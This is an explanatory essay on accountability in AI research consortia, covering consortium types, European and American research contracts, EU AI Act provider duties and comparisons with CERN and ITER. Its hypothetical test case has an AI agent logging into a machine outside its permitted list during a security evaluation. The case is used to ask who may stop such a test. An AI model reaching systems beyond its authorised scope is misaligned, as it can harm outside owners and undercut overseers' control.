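# Governance and accountability in AI research consortia: oversight, responsibility and emergency consultation

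## What is an AI research consortium, and why is it hard to say who is accountable in one?

An AI research consortium is a group of independent organisations that research artificial intelligence together under an agreement. Some consortia also form a legal body, such as a registered association, while others have only the agreement. One member usually acts as coordinator, representing the group to funders or regulators and managing the joint work. Organisations pool their efforts because few of them have everything the research needs. Training a large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce text of its own, requires a supercomputer, engineers who can run it and data in every language the model should handle. Testing such a model for dangerous behaviour requires people who know how to provoke that behaviour and who preferably do not work for the company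 that made the model.

When one company does research alone, anyone who wants an explanation of a bad decision at least knows where to ask. A consortium has several places to ask, and the people in each can often, in good faith, refer the question to another.

### Five kinds of consortium

Some consortia form to build an open model, which outsiders can download and study. BigScience, which ran from January 2021 to the middle of 2022, trained a model called BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, the project grew out of an effort by the AI company Hugging Face and French language researchers. In *BigScience*, Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), who took part in it, report that over 1,200 people registered, that 30 working groups divided up the research, and that the project never became a legal entity. On a strict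 reading, it was a gathering of individuals more than of organisations, but an official calls it a consortium in *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, the announcement by CNRS, France's national research organisation.

OpenEuroLLM, which builds open models for European languages, is more formal. Its *First year progress and next steps* (2026) describes a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and computing centres, coordinated by Charles University in Czechia and co-led by the company AMD Silo AI. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, one of the partners, the work began on 1 February 2025 with funding from the European Commission.

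Governments also set up consortia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) created the AI Safety Institute Consortium to bring together companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups. One member, a software trade association, counted more than 200 others at the launch, ranging from Amazon to a company that provides mental health care for children. Members promised to contribute to guidelines, tools and measurement methods.

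Industry bodies are another kind of consortium. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on the safety of the most capable models. The AI Alliance, which has a wider range of projects, publicly describes its structure as two linked American non-profits, a charity and a trade association. Each has a board that generally stays out of daily project decisions.

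A testing partnership is much smaller. A developer supplies a model, an outside organisation (a third-party evaluator) tests it, and a cloud company rents out the machines the test runs on. METR, a non-profit evaluator that also joined the NIST consortium, was still called ARC Evals when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in 2023. Such a partnership may have no name, no joint board and no document that all the parties have signed.

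The last kind, a joint laboratory that several governments would fund and run together, is so far only a proposal. Its advocates often use CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about consortia. Responsibility is the duty to do a task or make a decision. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be penalised for harm. For example, an engineer assigned to watch a test overnight is responsible for watching it. If she falls asleep and a review board can question her and act on her answer, she is also accountable. If the test damages another company's computers and a court orders her employer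 to pay, the employer is liable.

In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014) uses "responsibility" to mean having contributed to a past outcome, and "accountability" to mean having to answer for it or face sanctions. He argues that the two should fall on the same people, because people have little reason to take more care if they expect to answer for things they could not influence, or if they could prevent a harm but know that nobody will ask them about it.

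The most useful definition of accountability for present purposes comes from a study of the European Union. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", a synonym for almost anything that people like about government. He replaced it with a relation between two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor may be a person or an organisation. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional tribunal. The relation runs through these steps:

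1. The actor has an obligation, formal or informal, to inform the forum about its conduct and to justify it.
2. The forum can put questions, about the facts or about whether the conduct was legitimate.
3. The forum can pass judgement.
4. The actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last step, in which the actor may face consequences. Bovens keeps it because an actor who cannot face consequences is merely providing information, but he requires only that consequences be possible. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman with no power to punish can still obtain redress. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but they report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. By the same reasoning, an evaluator with no power over a developer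 could be part of a working system of accountability, as long as its findings reach somebody who has that power.

The definition excludes several things that often pass for accountability in AI. A developer that publishes a long safety report is being transparent, but Bovens would say there is no forum unless a particular body has the job of examining the report and can demand answers. Partners who give their views before a launch are taking part in the decision, which is also valuable but different from accountability. Control is a broader category that includes accountability, direct orders and financial incentives. A cloud company that can switch off a machine therefore has control over a test, whether or not anyone owes it an explanation.

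BigScience's ethical charter shows how easily a statement about accountability can omit the forum, meaning those to whom the actor must answer. Its members wrote that they are accountable both as individual contributors and as a collective research entity, but that sentence does not specify to whom.

Bovens treats accountability as retrospective by nature, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later restatement, also describes it as basically after the fact, even when the forum watches the actor at work. People adjust their conduct when they expect questions, so a forum that meets next month can influence what someone does tonight, but it cannot make the decision for them. A consortium therefore needs both a forum to question people afterwards and somebody with the authority to act at the time, and it may well have one without the other.

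### The problem of many hands

Bovens's scheme assumes that the forum knows whom to question. The usual name for the case where it does not, "the problem of many hands", comes from Thompson (1980), *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" (Thompson, 2004, *The Problem of Many Hands*, a reprint of that essay). Thompson rejects two common responses, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone. The leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and the ritual tends to end the search for anyone else responsible. Blaming everyone equally ignores what each person did.

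Thompson's alternative is to trace responsibility to individuals further than most people think possible. People are responsible for an outcome to the extent that their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) then considers the excuses people give. A common one in organisations is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true, because staff are replaceable, but if it excuses one person, it also excuses the colleague who would have taken their place, and eventually everyone. Ignorance is a better excuse, though a limited one. It does not excuse an executive who failed to foresee that a particular crew would skip a particular check if she should have known that such mistakes were probable, for instance because the crew had strong reasons to hurry.

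It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly. Thompson's example is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an oil rig explosion in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and led to the release of nearly 5 million barrels of oil. No one can identify the individual who caused the environmental damage as a whole, but an investigator has a better chance of finding out who failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well. Even so, Thompson wrote in 2014 that investigations and court cases had not entirely settled which of the several companies and individuals were responsible.

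Thompson concedes that even after an investigator has given every individual their share of the blame, the harm may still be far larger than all the shares together. He does not object to fining the organisation, but he does object to stopping there, since a fine alone either blames all its members equally or excuses them all. He proposes naming particular people as overseers, who would watch how the organisation works and change it or recommend changes, so that next time it is clear who should have noticed the problem. He admits that this, ironically, adds to the number of people involved. He also admits that overseers must be independent, yet much of what they need to know comes from friendly colleagues on the inside. This conflict matters for any outside evaluator.

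*Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (2024), a theoretical economics paper on teams, points in a similar direction. It finds that when everyone is jointly responsible, members can free-ride on the team's reputation. Making one person responsible can solve this, but only if nobody can punish the others. Thompson would want the others to answer for their own part. A consortium that names a single responsible person therefore has to decide whether the other members should also be answerable, and a model without data is weak grounds for exempting them.

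### Why a consortium makes it worse

Thompson and Bovens wrote mainly about governments, where the many hands tend to belong to one organization. Bovens lists four ways a forum can choose whom to question, and each works less well when the actor is a consortium.

The forum can question the organisation as a whole only if there is one, and BigScience had no legal entity. Akiki and colleagues explain that setting one up would have taken too long, and that the informal arrangement let people join without too much oversight from their main employers. This was a sensible way to get volunteers quickly, but it left outsiders with no corporate body to complain to.

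The forum can also start at the top of the hierarchy and let each manager question the level below. The members of a consortium have separate employers, so no single manager is above them all. Charles University coordinates OpenEuroLLM, but it cannot promote or dismiss the engineers at its partner companies, as their own managers can.

A forum can also make any one member answer for everyone. Bovens finds this hard to defend morally except in small, collegiate bodies such as some cabinets. It also has a practical defect in a consortium, because a member that expects to be blamed for its partners' actions can leave. Departures weaken accountability even when nobody intends them to. Bovens observes that officials often move on before anyone can see whether their rules worked, leaving "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". When a whole organisation leaves a consortium, it may take with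 it the staff who remember why the group made a decision.

The remaining option is to judge each individual on their own contribution, which Thompson and Bovens both consider the fairest approach. This requires a record of who did what and who knew what. Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work for 365 of BigScience's 1,200 registered participants. The 24 people who answered their closing survey rated communication within working groups very well and communication between groups much lower, though so few responses prove little. Competing companies also have reason to withhold information from each other. The AI Alliance tells participants never to bring confidential information into its projects, discussions or events, partly to comply with competition law. The rule is reasonable, but it also allows a member to say truthfully that it did not know what its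 partner knew.

Delegation makes it harder to say who is accountable, because each party can believe that the next one is checking. The European Commission pays for OpenEuroLLM, the coordinator manages it, the partners do the research, and some of the work runs on four supercomputers that other institutions operate. Each member also answers to its own forums: a company to its shareholders and the courts, a university to academic peers, and a public funder to auditors and ministers. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The forums apply different standards, so a decision that meets one forum's standards may fail by another's.

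A consortium can be at least as accountable as a single firm. It can have an evaluator with no stake in the product work alongside the people who built it, and its members have to write down who does what, which colleagues in one company might leave to habit. How much the written agreement helps depends on whether it covers the right things.

### A test case

A hypothetical consortium of seven members is testing whether a new model can find security flaws in computer networks. The model works as an agent, which means it can run commands and use accounts without a person approving each step.

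| Member | Part in the work | Position during a test |
|---|---|---|
| First developer | Trained the model | Can withdraw access to the model; does not see the evaluator's live logs |
| Second developer | Wrote the software through which the model runs commands | Can disable that software; has nobody on duty at weekends |
| Cloud host | Rents out the machines and the network | Can shut the machines down; does not read what customers do on them |
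| Outside evaluator | Designs and runs the tests | Sees every command; works on the first developer's terms |
| First university | Coordinator | Knows whom to call at each member; controls no machines |
| Second university | Wrote the list of systems that the model may touch | Can say what the list was supposed to cover |
| Public funder | Pays for the project | Can withhold the next payment; receives reports every quarter |

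On a Friday evening, an engineer at the evaluator sees the model log in to a machine that is not on the list. The list may be wrong, or the machine may belong to somebody outside the consortium. The test has been running for four days, and stopping it will destroy the results. The engineer could end the session with one command, but she does not know whether her employer's agreement with the developer allows it, and her manager is not answering the phone.

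In a consortium, it can be unclear who may stop a run: the engineer, the developer whose model it is, the host whose machines it is using, or only the members together. It can also be unclear whom the engineer must tell, how soon, and whether that includes the owner of the machine. If she sends an email and goes home, and nobody acts before Monday, the consortium may not know who has to explain why nobody acted over the weekend, to whom, and what can happen to them.

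## Who answers for a safety decision under the members' contracts and the law?

To learn whether she may stop the test, the engineer in the example would naturally look first at the contracts her employer has signed. Depending on who funds and hosts the work, she may find a consortium agreement, a cooperative research agreement with a government agency, or a memorandum of understanding. Their decision procedures suit budgets and intellectual property better than a test that goes wrong on a Friday evening. The law adds its own duties and may place them on a member that has little power under the contracts.

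### The European consortium agreement

A consortium funded by Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, works under two contracts. The grant agreement binds the members to the funder, and the consortium agreement binds them to one another. University College Dublin's *Consortium Agreements for EU Horizon Europe award (DESCA model)* describes the consortium agreement as mandatory for every project with several beneficiaries, and adds that the European Commission endorses no particular model. In practice most people start from the DESCA model, which BayFOR, the Bavarian research funding agency, describes as the de facto standard in *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026).

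The rules that follow come from version 2.0 of DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), which version 2.1 replaced in March 2026. BayFOR lists changes concerning partners who receive no EU money, claims against the people or firms a member uses to do its work, and the Belgian law that governs the contract, but none concerning safety decisions.

The main decision-making body is a general assembly, in which each member has one representative and one vote. Two-thirds of the members must attend, and a decision needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If the consortium in the example used this model, six organisations would sign, because the funder would not be a party. Four would make a quorum, and three of those four could approve a decision.

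The members could not make a binding decision quickly. The chair must give seven days' notice of an extraordinary meeting, then has ten days to send out draft minutes, and members have 15 days to object to the minutes before any decision binds them. A request made on the Friday evening would produce a binding decision between 22 and 32 days later. Voting in writing is faster, but members must have at least ten days to reply, and they can veto the result for 15 days after they learn of it. Any member can veto a decision if it can show that the decision would severely affect its work, costs, liabilities or other legitimate interests. The first developer could probably veto a decision to stop the test, and the evaluator could probably veto a decision to continue.

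DESCA also lists the decisions that belong to the assembly, including changes to the project plan, the entry and exit of members, breaches of contract, and proposals to the funder to suspend all or part of the project. The list has no item on safety. The assembly may take up other matters on its own initiative, so it could vote to stop a dangerous test, but the list does not require a member to bring that decision to it.

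The coordinator, here the first university, can call every member but has no authority to order any of them to do anything. It chairs the meetings, keeps the address list and passes documents between the members and the funder. It may not make binding declarations for another member unless one of the contracts explicitly allows it, and it "shall not enlarge its role beyond the tasks specified".

The agreement requires each member to promptly notify the funder and the other members of any significant problem "likely to affect the Project". An unexplained login on an outsider's machine surely qualifies. But this duty protects the project and doesn't extend to the machine's owner. The official route to the funder isn't built for emergencies either. Under the standard grant contract, the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026), communications go through an online portal, and a formal notification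 that nobody opens counts as received after ten days.

### Who pays for harm under the European contracts

The contracts handle money more thoroughly than they handle stopping, and the result depends on who suffers the loss.

If one member harms another, DESCA limits what it owes. The injured member cannot recover indirect losses, such as lost profit or lost contracts, unless the other breached confidentiality. The members also cap total liability at once or twice the responsible member's share of the project's costs. Neither limit protects a member that acted wilfully or with gross negligence. A member that leaks a secret may therefore owe its partner for lost business, while one that carelessly lets a test run on does not, unless its carelessness amounts to gross negligence. An engineer deciding whether to telephone the owner of the strange machine would want to know whether the call would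 breach confidentiality.

A member that harms an outsider is "solely liable" for damage that results from its own part of the work. This rule is sensible when one member's work caused the damage, but it provides no way to divide liability when several members contributed, as both developers, the evaluator and the host did in the example. According to DESCA's notes, the members can limit liability only among themselves. The owner of the machine never signed the contract, so the owner can sue whichever member the general law allows.

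The second university's list of permitted systems makes this harder. Under DESCA, a member that supplies information does not warrant that the information is fit for its purpose, and the member that receives it is "entirely and solely liable" for how it uses the information. But the supplier must take reasonable measures to ensure that the information is accurate. If the list was wrong, the university would cite the lack of warranty and the evaluator would cite the duty to take reasonable measures. I expect a court would ask how carelessly the university compiled the list, but the members would do better to agree before a test on who is liable for errors in it.

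Under the European Commission's grant agreement, the funder is not liable for damage to the members or to third parties, "including for gross negligence". The members must compensate the funder for damage they cause it through gross negligence or a wilful act. They are also "jointly responsible for the technical implementation of the action", so if one member fails to do its part, the others must find somebody to do it without extra money. This joint duty to complete the work does not make every member liable for every accident.

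Stopping the test unnecessarily could also be a breach, because DESCA requires members to do their tasks promptly and on time. The consequences are limited, though. A member in breach normally gets 30 days to put things right, the assembly can expel it only for a substantial breach, and the limits on liability apply to a mistaken stop as they do to other mistakes. Lump-sum grants create more pressure not to stop, because they pay for completed packages of work. If one member's improper work costs another member its payment, the first may have to compensate the second. DESCA's notes distinguish improper work from technical impossibility and from events beyond anyone's control, but they do not mention a package left unfinished because somebody stopped it for safety. The evaluator in the example works on the first developer's terms, which may be much stricter than DESCA's.

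Despite these gaps, the general assembly meets Bovens's definition of a forum. It can require information from a member, decide that the member broke its obligations, and in serious cases end its participation. However, it judges members against the contracts, so a developer that ignores a danger does not breach them if they did not require it to act on that danger. The assembly also consists of the members' own representatives, who need one another's cooperation for the rest of the project and may have contributed to the same mistake.

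The members also answer to a second, more distant body, the funder. It can end the grant, or one member's part in it, on grounds that include a breach of the grant's ethics or security rules, but it must first give the members 30 days to respond. Termination can therefore penalize past conduct but is too slow to help in an emergency.

### The American research agreement

In the NIST consortium, by contrast, each member signs its own contract with NIST. The contracts are similar, and each is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets American government laboratories do research with outside organisations. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, the agency has dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name, widened its aims to include innovation and adoption, and sent existing members amended contracts. It still requires members to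 sign a CRADA unless the law does not allow them to.

NIST decides who joins, and it admits only legal entities. Each organisation's contract must name every individual who takes part, including people who help informally or briefly, and a new colleague cannot start until NIST has completed an amendment. This is tedious for members, but it partly addresses the problem of many hands because NIST has a list of participants before the work begins. BigScience had to reconstruct who had contributed to its model. NIST's list will not, however, show who took a particular decision.

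The FAQ does not cover who may stop a joint test or who pays if one causes damage. According to the FAQ, the amended CRADA limits members' public statements about the consortium to a short approved text, and NIST reviews external articles before publication. An agency has good reason to stop companies from advertising its apparent approval, but these restrictions could make a member hesitate to warn outsiders about a problem in the consortium's work. A clause that expressly permits safety warnings would remove any doubt that they are allowed.

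The research programme includes safety, since one of the six planned groups deals with chemical and biological security. But studying safety differs from overseeing it, and NIST separates the two in at least one of its testing contracts. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, which covers companies that submit language models to the ARIA evaluation programme, states that NIST will not test the models for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". A company that takes part therefore cannot reasonably claim afterwards that the government had checked its model, and a partner cannot assume that NIST would have warned of a problem.

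### The memorandum of understanding

A memorandum of understanding records what the parties plan to do together. It usually creates no duties that a court would enforce, although this depends on its wording, not its title. The Department of Energy (2024) signed one about AI research with the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department. Its operative wording is that the departments "intend to collaborate through mutual visits", exchanges of information and plans for possible joint research. Staff of the Department of Energy's laboratories could join the NIST consortium only "through a separate agreement".

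Similar language appears in a 2024 NIST announcement about testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The American AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, "plans to provide feedback" to the two companies on possible safety improvements. The announcement describes no promise by either company to act on that feedback.

Where a memorandum is the only document, each party keeps the powers it already had, and none gains the power to stop another. The general law determines who is liable for any harm. Agencies and companies can agree on a memorandum quickly and start talking to each other, and they may need little more to exchange research findings, but it is a poor basis for deploying an AI agent on a network.

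### When a consortium becomes a provider under EU law

Consortium members divide duties among themselves by contract, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties regardless of what they sign. For general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, the Act places most of these duties on the "provider". This is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even free of charge.

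The definition is easy to apply to a single company but awkward to apply to a consortium. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a consortium that has a model developed for it by different people or organisations and places it on the market. In that case, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", but "the collaborative or the consortium might be the provider" instead. The Commission requires a case-by-case assessment.

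In its other examples, a company that develops a model and releases it is the provider, and so is one that pays somebody else to develop a model and then releases it, but a website that only hosts the model for download is not. In the seven-member example, the first developer would probably be the provider if it released its model under its own name, even though the partners had tested it. If all the members built a model for joint release, the question would be whether the first university, as coordinator, was the provider.

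The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties that the EU AI Act places on a model's provider. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

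A university that controls no machines cannot do most of this alone, because it needs the developer's training records, the evaluator's logs and the host's security arrangements. DESCA requires members to supply information that a consortium body reasonably needs for its tasks, but it also forbids the coordinator from expanding its role. The coordinator may therefore be legally accountable for risks that it has no authority under the contract to reduce, a mismatch that Thompson warns against.

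Making the consortium itself the provider would avoid making one member responsible for everything, and a consortium with a legal body could hire staff and hold insurance for that role. This would be harder for an informal group like BigScience. The Act's phrase "other body" might cover such a group, but somebody would still have to receive the Commission's letters and pay its fines, and the Commission does not explain in its example who that would be.

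The guidelines are not legally binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its timetable provides for fines from 2 August 2026. A consortium that disagrees with the Commission about who its provider is may have to argue the point in court.

Provider status can also move after the project ends, if a former member trains the model further. The European Commission treats that member as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a rough test, it suggests checking whether the extra training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most adaptations will fall below that level, in which case the member takes on no duties as a model provider and the original provider keeps its duties for the original model. A consortium that dissolves on schedule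 therefore needs to decide who will keep its records and answer questions about its model.

### The research exclusion and state laws

Some researchers are right to assume that the AI Act does not apply to their work. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university model loses this exclusion if a company partner also builds it into a product. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

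The pre-market exclusion ends when the members place the model on the market or put it into service, which can happen earlier than they expect. The European Commission's examples include a first upload to a public catalogue, access through a cloud service, and internal use that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. Handing a model to an evaluator for testing is not among the examples. Supplying a model counts as making it available on the market only if it is done in the course of a commercial activity, but the supply can be free of charge.

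A consortium that hopes to release its model should comply with the EU AI Act during training. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that a provider's obligations begin at the start of the main training run and continue from then on. If members wait until release to start keeping records, some of what they need will no longer exist or will have left with a partner.

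Neither exclusion helps with the strange machine either, because both remove only duties under the AI Act. Other laws still apply, including those on damage and on unauthorised access to computers. I am not sure whether an accidental escape from a closed test counts as "testing in real-world conditions", and a consortium would be unwise to rely on the answer.

American states have instead placed duties on developers. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including their affiliates', exceeds $500 million. The definition does not cover an evaluator that only tests models or a cloud host that only rents out machines. A university would normally fall outside it only because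 its models are too small. The definition does not settle who the developer is when several organisations train one model together, and two members might both fit it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 explicitly exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. Later amendments changed which developers the act covers, so a university that wants to rely on this exemption should check the current text. In either state, a member that falls outside the act's definition has no developer's duties under it, no matter how much the member knew about the danger.

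### The seven members, cell by cell

The table shows how these rules apply to the example if the project has a Horizon Europe grant and every member except the funder has signed an unmodified DESCA agreement. "Empty" marks a question that neither the contract terms nor the laws described above settle.

| Work | Who is responsible | Who is accountable, and to whom | Who is liable | Clause that would fill the gap |
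|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | First developer, under the project plan | First developer, to the assembly and the funder. Empty: dangers that no contract mentions | First developer, for damage from its own work | Safety conditions in the project plan, so that ignoring one is a breach |
| Testing | Evaluator runs the test. Empty: who may stop it | Evaluator, to the first developer and the assembly. Empty: who must explain a decision to continue | Each member, for its own work. Empty: the shares when several contributed | Named people who may stop a test, and agreed shares of any damage |
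| Hosting | Host, for the machines and network. Empty: who watches for misuse | Host, to the assembly, for its agreed tasks. Empty: who must explain an unanswered warning | Host, for its own work. Empty: its share of joint damage | A contact on duty who must act on a stop request |
| Release | Empty, unless the project plan names who decides | The provider, to the European Commission: usually the coordinator for a joint model, or the first developer for its own | The provider, for fines. Empty: whether the others reimburse it | A named provider, with rights to information and cooperation |

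The most urgent gap is in the testing row, and a short clause would fill it: "The evaluator's engineer on duty may stop a test if she reasonably believes that it has reached a system outside the agreed list. No member may claim compensation for a stop made in good faith, or treat it as improper performance of the work." This gives her the authority to stop a test and removes the financial reason not to, even when stopping would leave a work package unfinished under a lump-sum grant. The first developer would have to accept the same wording in its separate contract with the evaluator, because otherwise a stop allowed under one contract could breach the other.

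If a nervous engineer ends a test unnecessarily, the members lose some computing time and a few days, but that loss stays within the consortium. The owner of the unfamiliar machine has not agreed to bear any loss. Developers may still object to losing four days of results, and the members might reasonably ask the engineer to pause the test before ending it, if the software allows.

The release row needs more negotiation. If the coordinator is to be the provider, it should have the right to see training and test records, to refuse a release and to recover fines caused by another member's failure. Members that don't want to give a university that much power over their model could form a legal body to act as provider, or let the developer release the model under its own name and accept the provider's duties. All three arrangements are workable, but members should choose one before the Commission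 asks who the provider is, because by then each member will have a reason to name another.

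## How do large scientific collaborations divide responsibility for safety?

Large physics and spaceflight projects have had longer than AI consortia to work out who is responsible for safety. CERN, the ITER fusion reactor in southern France and the International Space Station all involve partners with different employers and governments. CERN relies on its authority as host of the site, ITER has a single organisation that is accountable to the nuclear regulator, and the space station has a lead partner that decides when the others cannot agree.

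### CERN and its visiting experiments

CERN, an intergovernmental laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, builds and runs particle accelerators, the largest of which is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Most of the physicists who use the accelerators work for universities and institutes elsewhere. About 11,000 scientists from around the world used the facilities in 2021, while CERN's own staff included some 2,500 engineers and technicians.

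The visitors organise themselves into experiments. In CMS, one of the largest at the LHC, institutes from dozens of countries built a detector together and now run it. The institutes and their funders sign a non-binding memorandum of understanding that lists what each will build, staff and pay for.

CERN can enforce safety rules because it has authority over the site. Under its safety policy, these rules apply to everyone who takes part in CERN's activities or is present on its site, "independently of their status". A visiting engineer therefore has to follow them even if a university on another continent pays her salary. Where CERN has no rule on a subject, French or Swiss law applies, depending on which country the work takes place in.

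Responsibility starts with the individual, who must comply with the rules and carry out any safety duties that CERN or the experiment assigns. Above the individual, each large experiment has a Group Leader in Matters of Safety (LEXGLIMOS), and smaller experiments have a safety officer. CERN's vacancy notice *Safety Officer (LEXGLIMOS) for the CMS Experiment* lists duties that include leading the safety team, keeping the experiment's technical coordinator informed, and assessing what people at CMS need to meet their safety obligations. The post is in CERN's physics department, so the collaboration's safety lead works for CERN, the host laboratory.

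CERN's safety unit tells an experiment early on which safety requirements apply. CERN's *Launch Safety Agreement* template makes the document listing these requirements part of a permanent safety folder, which the project leader or a safety officer must keep up to date for as long as the equipment exists. For experiments with major safety implications, the unit also grants or withholds safety clearance on behalf of the Director-General, as CERN's *Safety at work* explains. The Director-General is ultimately responsible for safety, and the unit reports directly to him.

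CERN leaves responsibility for safety with the managers who direct the work, so that adding safety officers doesn't encourage everyone else to stop paying attention. Its safety regulation requires every project to put its safety organisation in writing, but states that these arrangements "shall in no way replace" the responsibilities of line management. There are exceptions for specialist subjects. According to a CERN training presentation, the radiation protection group is solely responsible for radiation protection, and the medical service for occupational medicine. Two people may still each assume that the other has checked something, but an investigator can start with the safety folder.

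CERN also sets deadlines for investigating accidents. The Director-General has three working days to classify an event as a major safety incident and must then appoint a group to analyse it. The group reports within ten days, and within another five days the Director-General convenes a board to draw conclusions. This procedure is good for investigating a fire or a helium leak, but less suitable for reviewing management's own decisions, because the Director-General appoints the investigators.

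### Who checked that the LHC was safe?

Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions could create a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Either might in theory destroy the Earth. Physics World reported that two critics, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, had filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the LHC from starting. The court dismissed the suit later that year for lack of jurisdiction.

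CERN's management asked a group of physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group, to review the earlier safety studies. The group's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), reaffirmed a 2003 study's conclusion that the collisions presented no danger. Its main argument was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been producing higher-energy collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the stars. According to its first page, four of the five authors worked in CERN's theory division.

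The president of CERN's Council, which represents its member states, then asked the Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names a panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, and the full committee endorsed their review. In Bovens's terms, CERN's management was the actor, and the Council was a forum that could question it and had its own advisers. When the report appeared in a journal that September, CERN (2008) quoted the Director-General, Robert Aymar, as dismissing any suggestion of risk as "pure fiction".

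A month later, three researchers at Oxford objected to this kind of certainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

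A safety report estimates only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the LHC report, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is reliable enough to justify acting as if the overall risk were that small.

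Published science sometimes contains serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that top journals give. They also cite the safety argument for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, which treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed in 2005 that this reasoning was flawed, because nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction.

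Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely an LHC disaster would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. About 6.5 billion people were alive at the time, so even if society accepted an expected loss of 1,000 lives for the physics, the probability of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If there was one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was seriously flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative, but said they could find no plausible combination that met the limit without substantial further argument.

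The best defence of the safety case is that it combined several arguments. A companion paper by Steven Giddings and Mangano addressed black holes in three steps. First, several different theories imply that any black hole the LHC made would evaporate at once. Second, if black holes were stable, those from the LHC could be dangerous while those from cosmic rays stayed harmless only if black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not do. Third, if that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see. The argument would therefore fail only if all three steps were wrong. Ord and colleagues agree that the combination is much stronger than any one step and that independent arguments are the right way to reduce the risk of error, but they did not think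 the report should be the final word.

The objection seems to me logically correct but weaker as a reason for alarm, because a flaw in a proof of safety does not create a danger. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the Brookhaven argument, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original analysis had allowed. But nobody could have known that before they did the work, and the two reviews at CERN drew only on physicists. Ord and colleagues wanted an interdisciplinary group and a "red team" to argue that the danger was real. Either would have made it harder for the same assumption to pass unnoticed through both reviews.

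### ITER and the French nuclear regulator

ITER is an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could be a practical source of energy. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026), Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the others bears 9.1%. The members contribute most of this as parts rather than money. Each has a "domestic agency", a separate legal entity that employs its own staff and signs its own contracts with manufacturers.

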